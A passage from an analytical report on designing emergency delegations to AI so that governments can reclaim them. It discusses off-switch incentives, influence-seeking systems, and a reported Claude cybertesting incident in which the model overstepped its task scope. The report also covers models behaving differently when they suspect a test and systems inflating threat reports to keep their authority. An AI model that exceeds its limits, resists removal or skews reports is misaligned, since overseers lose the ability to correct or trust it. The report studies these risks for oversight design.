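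Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks we can learn very little about a trained system from this counting. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If we add 997 of these to the three working outcomes, 99.7% of the possible assignments favour Dreamland. It seems much more likely that the number of available states is a poor guide to what a system will do than that a ministry could retire almost any system by adding enough harmless states.

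Thorstad also points out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. This objection matters less here, because avoiding shutdown would be enough to stop a ministry from taking back the authority it gave the system.

An AI system might not try to keep authority even if keeping it would be useful to the system. Thorstad uses himself as an example: he could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, but concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

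Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that they will. He finds that power is useful for most goals, but that we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. An agent that is happy with most outcomes mainly wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few good ones. Tarsney thinks the argument predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. A system that allocates ventilators under a ministry that can call in auditors and rival suppliers is far from having such a chance. The argument is therefore a good reason to check whether a system would resist removal, but a poor basis for estimating how likely it is to resist.

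### The off-switch game

A system trying to help people can have a reason to let them switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth

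0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If the human knows which case it is, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, which is worth 0. Deferring to her is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot gains 4 on average by deferring, because the human prevents a loss of 20 in a fifth of cases. It therefore prefers to keep its off switch working, even though the action is probably good by its own estimate.

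This reason disappears as the robot becomes surer of its own judgement. In the table, the payoffs stay the same and only the robot's confidence changes. The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to err whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a human who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot does better by acting |
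|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses something if the human might make a mistake. Sometimes it shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the incentive not to defer depends on how confident the robot is, so a robot that is confident but wrong has it too.

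An emergency can weaken an AI system's incentive to defer to officials, because hurried officials make more mistakes. The incentive can weaken further as officials lose the skills to do the work themselves. After several years, the system may have good reason to trust its allocations, while the officials who want the job back may never have done it. Even a system whose only goal was to save lives might then calculate that patients would be safer if it kept control.

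Designers can't fix this just by making a system doubt everything, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding doubt reduces a system's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions about the robot's beliefs and human error as typically unrealistic, so it works out the robot's choice for any pattern of either.

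More importantly, the game assumes that the robot wants what is good for the human. An influence-seeking system cannot learn from an official's veto whether an action serves its own goal, so it lacks this reason to defer.

### Keeping authority without trying to

A system can also help prolong its own authority without aiming to. Suppose the ministry asks its ventilator system whether officials should take over again. If the developer trained the system on users' ratings, and users preferred reassuring reports, it may answer that everything is going well and recommend no change.

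The other half of Christiano's essay describes effects like this. Machine learning is good at goals that are easy to measure, so a system may reduce reported crime without preventing much crime. If the ministry judges a ventilator system by recorded delays, the system might similarly improve the records more than the care. Officials who relied on those records would see no reason to take the job back.

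Selection can have the same effect after training, even if nobody designed the systems to recommend themselves and the systems have no goals. Suppose 100 ministries each use one AI system, and half of the systems happen to give advice that favours their own continued use. Each year, ministries keep 90% of the systems that recommend themselves and 50% of the others. After three years, about 36 of the first group and 6 of the second remain, so the share of systems that recommend themselves has risen from 50% to about 85%.

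Officials may not be able to tell from a system's advice alone whether it is trying to keep its authority, and the advice may also be correct. Christiano sees no clear line between simple bias and influence-seeking, but the difference matters in an audit. A system with a simple bias will probably show the same bias to an auditor, whereas an influence-seeking system might behave differently if it noticed the audit.

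### What do the latest risk reports conclude?

Anthropic has become slightly less confident about the safety of its Claude models. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged it very unlikely that the company had missed severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour generally. But in September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", because of incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating remained low for Mythos 5.2 in November, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with it.

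In one incident, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

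Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This incident wasn't resistance to shutdown, and all four are closer to Carlsmith's faulty electricity system than to a system trying to keep power. But a model that ignores the limits of its task in order to finish it might also treat an official who wants to stop it as an obstacle.

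The incidents also weaken one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models are less likely than simpler systems to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. That may be true, but a model can give a good answer in conversation and still overstep during a long task.

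Outside checks on Anthropic's conclusions have been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation group METR. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

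Even if a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, it could still make it difficult for a ministry to retire it smoothly. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that some misalignment may appear only in particular contexts and be harder to find than the company expects. Tests can't easily reproduce the context of a real emergency.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that it suspects a test and that the suspicion affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

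cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 tests, and suspects a test in 43 of them. If it behaved well in those 43 only because it was suspicious, the better estimate is 2 out of 57, or 3.5%. That isn't a big correction, but it assumes that the 57 unsuspecting cases are like the ones that matter. They probably aren't, because a staged emergency in which officials order a powerful system to give up control is just the sort of situation that a model might recognise as a test.

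Tests could also overstate the danger, because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested by acting out the dramatic resistance that the testers appear to be looking for.

Withdrawing a system from real work avoids some of these problems. No resistance from Claude was reported during its removal from Maven, but this is weak evidence that AI systems would give up authority. By Christiano's argument, even an influence-seeking system would behave well while people can still do without it.

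## Would a delegation to AI be harder or easier to reverse than a legal emergency power?

A delegation to AI would usually be easier to reverse in law than an emergency power. An AI system has no veto, vote or term of office, so whoever gave it a job can order it to stop. Reversal could be harder in practice, because people who can do the job would have to be found to replace the system, and finding them probably costs more each year. The table compares typical delegations to AI with typical emergency powers.

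| | Legal emergency power | Work handed to an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block reversal? | Often the official who holds the power, for example by veto | The official who uses the system. The supplier can sue or delay |
| What does reversal cost? | Mostly votes, unless other laws have come to depend on the emergency | Hiring, training and slower work |
| How visible is it? | The law is usually public, though officials may use it in secret | There may be no record that anyone handed the work over |
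| Does it end by default? | Only if it has a sunset clause | The contract ends, but officials can renew it or hire a rival |
| Who defends it? | The executive and the agencies that use the power | The supplier, staff who rely on the system, and possibly the system itself if it is influence-seeking |

Much depends on whether the work still needs to be done after the crisis. When governments ended lockdowns, nobody had to take over the job of keeping people at home. But hospitals always need ventilators, so a ministry that switches off the AI system allocating them has to find someone else to do it. An AI system that did only work the crisis had made necessary, such as checking curfew passes, should be about as easy to give up as the curfew.

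### One order can remove a supplier

Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to take a power back from a president, a difficulty known as the retrieval problem. Removing an AI company from the federal government was much easier. O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*, report that on 27 February 2026 the president simply told agencies to stop. Anthropic sued, and courts reached conflicting decisions, but the company lost on appeal.

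The military stopped using Claude more than a month after its own deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026). That is a short delay compared with the American emergency over Iran, which has been in force since 1979. In late October, Toh and Mullins wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems, and that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. But the reports they link to about that struggle date from March, early in the process.

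The removal is good evidence that a supplier can't hold on to its role the way a president can. It is weaker evidence that authority given to AI would be taken back, because the work went to other AI models and the order came from an executive that wanted to keep using AI on its own terms. To make the Pentagon stop using AI for targeting, Congress would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

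Like laws with sunset clauses, AI contracts also end unless someone renews them. This gives officials a regular chance to leave, but when the NHS had that chance with Palantir, ministers chose to stay.

### Would people resist?

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of society without a sudden takeover, as institutions hand more work to AI and gradually stop responding to people. They call this gradual disempowerment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two influential versions of this argument. In the first, Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe AI displacing people from the economy, culture and government until the process becomes effectively irreversible. In the second, Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that build up until society collapses.

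Jedlička's main objection is that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. The people in them mostly watch as they lose control. But people who lose work or freedom tend to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios use it. Governments also regulate AI differently. The European Union and China have binding rules, while the United States has relied more on voluntary standards, so Jedlička doubts that every country would become dependent in the same way.

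This is a fair objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, and Posner and Vermeule made a similar one about the ratchet. But Jedlička's historical cases show that people resist, without showing that they succeed. He accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also expects AI to gain human defenders. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could join its owners in an "AI-loyalist" bloc with money and political influence.

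People also seem less likely to resist the kind of delegation a ministry makes in an emergency. The screenwriters knew that AI threatened their jobs. But a patient who doesn't get a ventilator may never learn that software made the decision, and the officials who used to make such decisions may be glad to have less work.

### Delegation without a record

A legal emergency power usually starts with a dated text, so its opponents know what to repeal. People can hand work to AI without one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults. One in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Many may have made that change without a manager deciding on it. If a ministry's staff did the same in an epidemic, nobody could say afterwards when the delegation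 began or what it covered.

*HAIF* (2026) proposes a framework in which teams of people and AI must keep a register of everything they delegate. It warns that organisations under pressure to produce more "ratchet delegation upward". This is plausible, but the paper uses the claim to argue for the framework's rules and does not measure it.

Even a register would miss cases in which officials think they are still deciding, and officials who don't realise they have handed over a decision have no reason to take it back. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which researchers secretly told AI agents which option to favour, and the people the agents were assisting chose that option 86% of the time. We can't tell how much the agents influenced those choices without knowing how often people would have chosen the same option anyway.

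Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that AI can also make failures harder for the public to see, because an efficient organisation deals with them internally. Niu compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. This fits the argument, but we would also see this pattern if capable governments made fewer mistakes.

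### Does cheaper AI make people too expensive?

As AI gets cheaper, people become more expensive by comparison. Emberson and Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Human wages have not fallen at anything like that rate.

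If the amount of work stays the same, falling AI prices affect rollback less than this suggests. Suppose a ministry can pay people £1 million a year to allocate ventilators or pay £100,000 for an AI system. A year later, at the rate of price decline Epoch AI reports, the system costs about £8,000. People have gone from 10 times as expensive as the AI to 130 times, but the ministry's annual saving has risen only from £900,000 to £992,000. It can never save more than the £1 million it would have paid people, so the next 13-fold fall in price will hardly matter.

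The price matters much more if the ministry uses cheap AI to do more work. The original £100,000 now buys 13 times as much, so the ministry might revise the allocation every hour instead of twice a day. Doing that by hand would cost £13 million. The ministry can still afford to go back to revising it by hand twice a day, but hospitals may have come to rely on hourly revisions. A military used to 1,000 targets a day has a similar problem.

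The estimate is also a rough guide to what a ministry would pay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, warn that test scores are an imperfect proxy for real costs. They found that the price of a given level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall fall lower, at 5- to 10-fold a year. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that real work needs retries and a person to check the results, and expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly. That seems right, at least while ministries still pay people to check the results.

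### How long does taking the work back remain worthwhile?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how time could turn a reversible delegation into one that officials keep. Suppose that taking a function back from an AI system is worth 50 to the ministry, and that doing so after t years costs

20 + 60(1 − e<sup>−0.3t</sup>).

The 20 is the cost of changing over even if the ministry acts immediately. The rest grows as experienced staff leave, skills erode and other systems come to rely on the AI. It grows quickly at first and then levels off, because fewer experienced staff remain to leave. The total can approach 80 but never reach it.

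| Years since the handover | Cost of taking the work back | Net gain if doing so is worth 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 1 | 36 | 14 |
| 2 | 47 | 3 |
| 3 | 56 | −6 |
| 5 | 67 | −17 |
| 10 | 77 | −27 |

The gain disappears when the growing part of the cost reaches 30, half of 60. That happens when e<sup>−0.3t</sup> = ½, or t = ln 2 / 0.3, about 2.3 years. If cheaper AI also reduced the value of taking the work back by 3 a year, the gain would disappear after about 1.8 years.

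Slower growth in the cost only postpones this deadline. If the rate were 0.1 instead of 0.3, taking the work back would stop being worthwhile after 6.9 years. But if the ministry keeps enough experienced staff that the cost can grow by at most 25 instead of 60, the total never exceeds 45, and taking the work back stays worthwhile indefinitely. There is a deadline only if the cost can grow by more than 30, so in this model how much capacity the ministry eventually loses matters more than how fast it loses it.

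By contrast, the two-thirds vote needed to override a veto (67 in the Senate) is the same in the twentieth year of an emergency as in the first, and each election gives opponents another chance. If they had a 10% chance of finding the votes in each two-year Congress, independent of the others, they would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 years (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Opponents of an AI delegation also get new chances, but each one is harder to use than the last.

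The difference is smaller in practice, because other laws can come to depend on a legal emergency, as they did in Israel and Hungary. But Hungary's legislators dealt with those laws in one sitting, and training a new generation of officials to take over from an AI would take longer.

### The reversibility threshold

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", a point beyond which an institution can't rebuild its people's abilities by normal means. Before that point, a government can still hire and train people who can question what its AI systems recommend. Beyond it, rebuilding those abilities would take so much money for so long that spending it on AI would always look better.

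This obstacle is economic, so a delegation that nobody would pay to reverse today may become worth reversing later. In the model above, taking the work back after five years costs 67. If a scandal raised the value of doing so from 50 to 70, it would become worthwhile again, nearly three years after the deadline had passed.

Nobody knows where the threshold lies for any real institution, and Sahoo leaves this as an open question. Sahoo does simulate it, with an equation in which people's capacity to challenge AI, C, changes each year according to

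C<sub>t+1</sub> = C<sub>t</sub>(1 − δD<sub>t</sub> − α).

In the simulations, institutions reach the threshold after 8 to 50 years, depending on the loss (δ) caused by handing a share (D) of decisions to AI and the further loss (α) in years when people don't use their capacity.

Sahoo finds it reassuring that a threshold appears at every setting, but the equation nearly guarantees this. Nothing in it lets capacity grow, so if people keep delegating a fixed share of decisions, capacity eventually falls below any chosen level. The evidence for the rates is also poor. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one of the papers cited for α, argues against decay over time.

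A real measurement would be difficult, partly because researchers would first need a way to measure capacity. Sahoo suggests tracking how often people challenge AI recommendations, but they might challenge fewer because the recommendations have improved. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people override, which would help separate careful agreement from rubber-stamping. But someone who can spot a bad allocation may still be unable to produce a good one.

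Researchers would then have to take AI away from similar organisations after different lengths of time and see which could resume the work. No health ministry would agree to such a test with ventilators. The Finnish accounting firm and the American engineers who remade Fogbank both relearned their tasks, so if a threshold exists for tasks like these, neither had crossed it. But failures may be harder to find, because an organisation that can't take its work back may never try.

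A threshold might be easier to look for in individuals. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) predicts that people keep most of their ability to work alone until they have delegated a certain amount, and then lose it quickly. A steady decline would refute this. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly, because a group's average can fall gradually even when each person's ability collapses suddenly. This would happen if one person's ability collapsed after a year, another's after two and a third's after three. The paper lacks a settled way to measure the collapse.

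Evidence that officials have delegated a lot therefore doesn't show that they have passed the threshold. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish three steps, each of which needs its own argument: the transfer of authority, the loss of people's influence, and the loss of any realistic way to restore it.

### When an official uses an emergency power through AI

The obstacles combine when an official holds an emergency power and exercises it through AI. Suppose a president uses IEEPA to freeze foreign accounts and an AI system chooses which ones. He could use his veto to protect both the power and the system. If Congress needed six years to find the votes, the delay caused by the voting rule would also create a practical obstacle, because the cost of returning the work to people in the model above would have risen to 70 by then, well over the 50 it is worth.

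If Congress decided that nobody should freeze the accounts, it could end the power and the system's job together. Taking the job back from the system is difficult when the work has to continue under ordinary law and the officials who would take over have never done it.

Niu describes a similar combination in Tang dynasty China. After the An Lushan Rebellion of 755–763, the emperors used eunuchs of the inner court to carry orders to their commanders because the regular bureaucracy was too slow. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to decide which reports reached the emperor first, and their commissioners eventually had more power than the chancellor. The emperor still had the formal right to decide everything. The eunuchs remained at court until 903, when a warlord had hundreds of them killed. He overthrew the dynasty four years later.

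An AI system that sorts reports for a president in a crisis would be in the same position as the eunuchs to shape his decisions, even if it had none of their ambitions. Congress could restrict his emergency power without reducing that influence, since no statute would have granted it.

AI could also reduce the number of people an official needs to carry out emergency powers. These powers usually depend on many people, some of whom object or, like Edward Snowden, leak what they know. If AI did more of the work, fewer people would have information to leak or orders to refuse. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues assume security forces equipped with AI would hold off a revolution, but he thinks they have barely explored how such a conflict would go.

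A supplier can refuse too, as Anthropic did, but a government that can easily switch suppliers can replace one that objects. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Easy replacement keeps an official from depending on one company, but it also removes a possible check on how the official uses the power.

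## How can an emergency delegation to AI be designed so that it can be reclaimed?

An emergency delegation to AI should be easiest to reclaim if it expires on a fixed date unless someone who doesn't benefit from it agrees to renew it, and if people can still do the work when that date comes. Lawyers have proposed several ways to arrange the expiry and renewal. Keeping people able to do the work takes staff, practice and money, but there is better evidence that this works.

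### Rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) looked for a way to let governments act quickly after a terrorist attack without keeping their new powers permanently. Under his proposal, the executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for a week, or up to two weeks if the legislature wasn't sitting. After the first vote, each extension would need a larger majority than the one before. The table applies this "supermajoritarian escalator" to a legislature of 100 members who all vote.

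| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive acts alone | One or two weeks | None | Not applicable |
| First approval | Two or three months | 51 | 50 |
| Second approval | Two months | 60 | 41 |
| Third approval | Two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each later approval | Two months | 80 | 21 |

After six to eight months, 21 opponents could end the emergency, whereas today a president may need only 34 supporters in the US Senate to keep one in force.

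Ackerman expects the rising vote threshold for extensions to encourage the executive to use its powers sparingly early on, because it will soon need the opposition's votes. The threshold also helps legislators who dislike the emergency but fear blame if another attack follows. They can vote for the emergency at first, when it would pass without them, and point to that vote when they oppose a later extension. But an executive that needs votes also has more reason to hide its mistakes, so Ackerman would give opposition parties control of the committees that oversee the emergency.

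South Africa's constitution requires a simple majority vote to extend a state of emergency the first time and 60% for later extensions. The government didn't use this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic. Instead, it declared a "state of national disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it a month at a time, and kept it in place for two years. Strict voting requirements do little if the government can avoid them by using another law.

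### The American bills

Several bills in the US Congress would make emergencies end by default, though each renewal would need only a simple majority. Aftergood (2019), in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, described an earlier bill as inverting the present law. Congress now has to act to end an emergency, and the president can veto its decision. Under the bills, Congress would have to vote to continue one, so a majority in either house could end it by doing nothing.

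The most detailed proposals are the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives, and the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*. PolicyRisk's *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025* summarises a third. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) calls for a much shorter time limit, which EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) describes.

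| Proposal | An emergency lapses unless Congress approves it within | Later limits | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somin | 10 to 14 days | Needs new legislation to continue | Published in November 2026 |
| ARTICLE ONE Act | 30 calendar days | New approval every year | Reintroduced in August 2026 |
| Limiting Emergency Powers Act | 30 days | New approval every two years | In committee in June 2026 |
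| National Emergencies Reform Act | 20 days on which each house meets | New approval every year, and a five-year maximum | Sent to committees in June 2025 |

Some details of emergency-powers bills matter as much as the deadlines. House leaders blocked a vote on tariffs in 2025 by adopting rules under which the days didn't count. The National Emergencies Reform Act counts legislative days, so the same tactic might let an emergency continue without a vote. The ARTICLE ONE Act counts calendar days, which nobody can stop. It also lets Congress approve some of the powers a president requests and refuse others, and it bars the president from declaring a new emergency over the same circumstances after Congress has failed to approve the first.

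The National Emergencies Reform Act excludes emergencies that rest only on IEEPA and related sanctions laws. The exclusion covers most emergencies in force, and probably also ones like those behind the 2025 tariffs.

None of these bills had become law by late November 2026. A House committee approved an earlier ARTICLE ONE Act in September 2024 (Office of Congressman Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026), but the current bills will die when this Congress ends in early January unless they pass first. Democrats will then control both houses (Milaninia, Heller and Terry, *What a Democratic Congress is Likely to do on Foreign Policy*, 2026). But President Trump will still have his veto (Political Wire, *Will Congress Finally Rein in the Presidency?*, 2026, quoting the New York Times), so the retrieval problem applies to the reform itself.

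### What should the grant to an AI system contain?

A grant of authority to an AI system should be in writing and name the task, the actions the system may take, the end date and the people who can stop it early. Caputo takes a similar lesson from American administrative law, in which Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An engineer could check an instruction such as "Disconnect any of these 40 substations if it shows signs of intrusion", but "Keep the grid stable" would be too vague.

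Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a system should have only the access it needs for its task, and that the rules should be stricter for actions that nobody can undo. They also suggest points at which a system must either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. A system can't pay damages, so only the second option makes much sense for a government unless the supplier accepts the liability.

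Caputo also argues that people should keep some decisions for themselves, such as where to set critical risk thresholds. People should probably also decide whether the emergency is over. An AI system that looks for cyberattacks will produce much of the evidence that cyberattacks are continuing, so it shouldn't also judge whether it is still needed.

Neither an AI system nor the officials who use it should decide whether an emergency justifies its powers. Roman consuls could appoint a dictator in a crisis, but Ackerman notes that a consul couldn't appoint himself and that the dictator had to leave office within six months. *The Constitution and Emergencies* (Canaparo and Larkin, 2023) describes an American law of 1792 that required a judge to certify that ordinary law enforcement couldn't cope before the president called out the militia against an insurrection. George Washington obtained the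 certificate in 1794, and the law itself expired after two years. For an AI system, the equivalent of the judge would be a regulator or legislative committee with no stake in the contract. That body also shouldn't rely on the same supplier's AI to review the evidence.

Requiring a larger majority for each renewal of emergency powers may work better for AI than for presidents. A legislature can bind a ministry to such a rule, because a ministry has no power to change the law. But the legislature can't firmly bind itself to an 80% requirement, because a later simple majority can usually repeal the statute that contains it.

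Administrative law offers less guidance on how to end a delegation, because most of its doctrines keep agencies within their limits while they operate, sometimes for a century. Courts require an agency to give its real reasons for a decision, but an AI system's explanation may not match what produced its answer. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI systems will eventually let people see an AI's reasons better than they can see an agency's. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law doesn't fit many of the problems AI raises.

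### Keeping people able to take over

An expiry date on an AI's authority is of little use if nobody can do the work after it passes. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that the AI would do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills. The share of work to set aside depends on how many people need practice. If a system handles 100 cases a month and ten staff each need one real case a month, the organisation has to reserve 10% of the cases for them.

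Staff who take over from AI may need to practise noticing that something is wrong more than carrying out the steps, a study of airline pilots suggests. When the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots could still fly well by hand, even if they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and noticing failed instruments without the automation's help.

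The best evidence for keeping a manual alternative comes from Ukraine, where hackers took control of three electricity companies' systems in December 2015 and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. No AI was involved, so the case supports keeping a fallback but doesn't show how long people would retain the skills to use it after AI took over their work.

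Rehearsals should also reveal tasks that nobody has written down. Even with a complete log of their software's decisions, the Finnish accountants might not have known to record depreciation differences. If they had worked without the program for one reporting period each year, a client's accounts would probably have failed to balance while they could still use the program to find out why. A good record therefore needs a list of the system's tasks and a manual procedure for each, as well as a log of who authorised what.

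The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to plan for leaving their technology suppliers. For services that support critical or important functions, firms must have documented exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must identify alternatives and work out how to move their data to another supplier or back in-house. Their contracts must give them access to their data in an easily usable format and require the supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

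A government could put the same terms in an emergency AI contract, but the law is too new to show whether such plans work when a bank has to leave its supplier. Exit rights also don't make anyone leave, as the NHS's decision to stay with Palantir shows. Somebody has to start looking for an alternative in time.

### From grant to return: a power grid under attack

Suppose hackers attack a country's electricity grid on 1 March 2027, and the attack begins to spread from substation to substation. Engineers can protect the rest of the network by disconnecting the infected parts, but only the grid company's AI system can assess dozens of substations in a few seconds.

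The energy minister signs a grant that the company and the regulator drafted the year before, without time pressure. It lets the system disconnect any of 40 listed substations, but never more than 300 megawatts of demand at once, and never a hospital's supply. An engineer must review each disconnection within 30 minutes, and only an engineer can reconnect anything. The digital keys that let the system operate the breakers expire with the grant. A parliamentary committee of 20 members, half of them from the opposition, decides whether to renew it.

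| Date | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Energy minister | Grants the authority for seven days |
| 8 March | Committee, with 11 votes needed | Renews it for two months by 18 to 2 |
| 14 April | Grid company's head of operations | Engineers run the network for a day while the system only records what it would have done |
| 7 May | Committee, with 12 votes needed | Renews it for two months by 13 to 7, but only for the 12 substations that engineers haven't yet secured |
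| 16 June | Head of operations | Engineers run the last 12 substations themselves for a day |
| 7 July | Committee, with 14 votes needed | Votes 12 to 8 for renewal, two votes short, so the authority ends |
| 7 January 2028 | National auditor | Checks that engineers are still making the decisions |

In the April trial, the engineers miss a step and a line trips. After each disconnection, the system has been adjusting safety settings at neighbouring substations, which nobody had listed as part of its job. The engineers add this step to their manual, and by the second trial in June they can do the work, though more slowly than the system.

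Before the July vote, the system reports 200 attempted intrusions in a month, which makes the emergency look far from over. The regulator's own security team checks a random sample of 50 and finds that only ten were real. That suggests about 40 real attempts, which is close to the number in an ordinary month before the attack.

After 7 July the system still monitors the network and alerts the engineers, but it can't open a breaker. For six more months the supplier has to help with the changeover and can't take on new tasks. If hackers attack again, the minister can grant another seven days only if a judge certifies that the attack is new and that the engineers can't contain it.

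The auditor visits in January to find out whether the engineers accept every warning without checking it, which would leave the system in charge. The auditor compares their decisions on days when they see the system's advice with their decisions on days when they don't.

### Would renewal become routine?

Renewal of emergency powers often becomes routine despite sunset clauses, as it has in Israel, Britain and France. American emergencies can be renewed without a vote. Bureaucracy Times' *Two Minutes on the Floor, Four Emergencies Renewed, and a Nuclear Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 5 November the House met for two minutes and the Senate for 29 seconds, while that day's Congressional Record carried four renewals.

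A rising bar makes this harder, because the power survives only if support for it grows. It also lets a small minority end something the country still needs, or demand an unrelated favour for its votes. In July, seven of the 20 committee members could have ended the grid system's authority in the middle of an attack. Ackerman can accept this risk because he thinks terrorism rarely threatens a state's survival, but a long attack on the power supply might. It would be safer to stop raising the bar at 60% or 70% for such systems, and to rely more on shrinking the grant at each renewal.

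Too many reviews can also make each review worse. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who get constant requests for approval start to approve them by habit. The researchers suggest letting low-risk actions through without asking for approval, and asking people to give reasons only when there is a lot at stake or a lot of uncertainty.

### Is spare capacity worth the cost?

Twelve extra engineers at $150,000 each would cost the grid company $1.8 million a year. If a failed return to manual control would cost $60 million, the engineers would pay for themselves by reducing the annual chance of that failure by more than 3 percentage points. These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate the cost of a failed return. But careful supervision of an AI system also costs money, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that for high-stakes work this cost could make people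 the cheaper option.

Spare staff are easy to cut in a quiet year. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change, and argues that procedures alone only delay the loss of the ability to reverse course. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions with such procedures lost that ability within 25 to 35 years, compared with 15 to 20 years without them. The model is weak evidence, but the reasoning is sound, because an official can't challenge an AI system's decision without knowing enough to see what is wrong with it.

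### Is a fixed end date dangerous?

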